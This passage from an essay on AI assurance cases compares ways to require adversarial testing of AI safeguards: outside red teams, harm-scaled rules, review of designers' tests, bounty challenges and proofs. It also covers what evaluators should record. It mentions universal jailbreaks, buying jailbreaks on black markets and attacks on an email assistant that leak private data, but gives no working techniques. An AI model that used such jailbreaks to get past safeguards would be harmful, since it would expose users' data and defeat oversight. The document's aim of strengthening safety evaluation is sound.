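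A company can keep the outside evaluators' attacks, rerun them cheaply on every new version, and pay for another full test only when it redesigns the defense or someone publishes a new kind of attack. Clymer and colleagues would also keep the red team working after launch. If its results suggest that the risk will exceed the agreed limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, which uses example figures, the risk took three months to reach the limit after someone released a universal jailbreak. They acknowledge that a month would be far too slow for harm that a person could cause within days.

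Independence doesn't guarantee competence. Independent, accredited laboratories certified the chips with the ROCA flaw. An outside evaluator may also be less independent than the contract suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies take part in evaluations voluntarily and control much of the contract, so an evaluator who hopes to test the next model may feel pressure to soften critical findings.

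The objection is valid against a rule that requires only independence. It doesn't justify relying on the designers, who may be no better at attacking their own defense and have more to lose from a bad result. A better rule would also require evaluators to demonstrate their skill, for instance by testing defenses with known flaws that haven't been disclosed to them, and would guarantee their right to publish any result.

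### Five ways to write the rule

Requiring every assurance case to include an attack by outside evaluators is the simplest rule to enforce, but it would use up scarce evaluators on products that can do little damage. *Key Institutional Considerations* gives the example of an AI model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails, and suggests that only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation.

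Most of the guidance favors stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. AMLAS applies this principle to the independence of testers, and Barrett and colleagues apply it to the confidence a case must provide. *Key Institutional Considerations* lists criteria for lawmakers, including how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much the system does on its own, and how many people it affects. This approach is weaker when a company rates its own product, because it has a reason to rate it as harmless. The reviewers of DeepMind's case therefore recommend that outsiders make their own assessment and compare it with the developer's.

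Independent review of the designers' tests takes less work than a new attack. A careful reader could have spotted Sabre's impossible results without running anything, and could notice that a company had tested an old version of its assistant. Reviewers who run no attacks are much less likely to discover one the designers never thought of, so review lowers m only a little when the designers lacked skill.

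Open challenges with rewards attract people who use different methods, which makes shared blind spots less likely. But when nobody submits a successful attack, it is unclear whether nobody could break the defense or the prize was too small to attract anyone who could. An attack may also be worth more to criminals than to the company. In the plan by Clymer and colleagues, the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets once they become cheap enough for a novice to afford.

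A mathematical proof, where one exists, can replace the search for attacks within its threat model. But the proved statement may not be the one that matters. AMLAS gives the example of a proof that a network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel value changes by 0.06 or more, which reveals little about how the network performs in rain. For the email assistant, nobody can define the set of possible attack emails precisely enough to prove anything useful about all of them.

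Under each option, readers can judge the result only if the authors of the case record how the evaluators worked:

| Option | Access | Time | Skill | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attack for every case | What the evaluators could see, and on which version | Hours worked and date | Results on earlier defenses | Every attack tried |
| Scaled to harm | The same, with reasons for any limits | Hours worked against the minimum for that level of harm | Comparison with the expected attacker | Every attack, and the hours since the last success |
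| Review of designers' tests | Code, logs and model that the reviewers received | Hours of testing and hours of review | Attack experience of both groups | The designers' own failed attempts |
| Open challenge | What participants knew and could try | Days open and number of attempts | Number of serious participants, and the prize | All attempts in the company's logs |
| Proof | Model and proof software, so that others can repeat it | Time allowed for each input | Who checked the software and the wording of the claim | Inputs without a proof, and attacks tried on them |

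The record of failed attacks is the easiest to leave out and among the most useful. If the evaluators of the email assistant were still finding better attacks on their last day, they would probably have found more with more time. If their last 200 hours of work produced no improvement, the 2% claim is more believable. The authors should also explain the doubts they dismissed. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reasons for each dismissal and how serious the problem would be if the authors were wrong, so a later reviewer can disagree with a specific judgment.

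A rule that demands stricter testing when a failure could do more harm answers the objections best, since it reserves the expensive tests for the cases that need them. It would probably require outside evaluators to attack the email assistant, because nobody can take back private data once it has leaked. If the assistant could only sort newsletters into folders, the designers' own test might be enough, provided that they published a full log of it.
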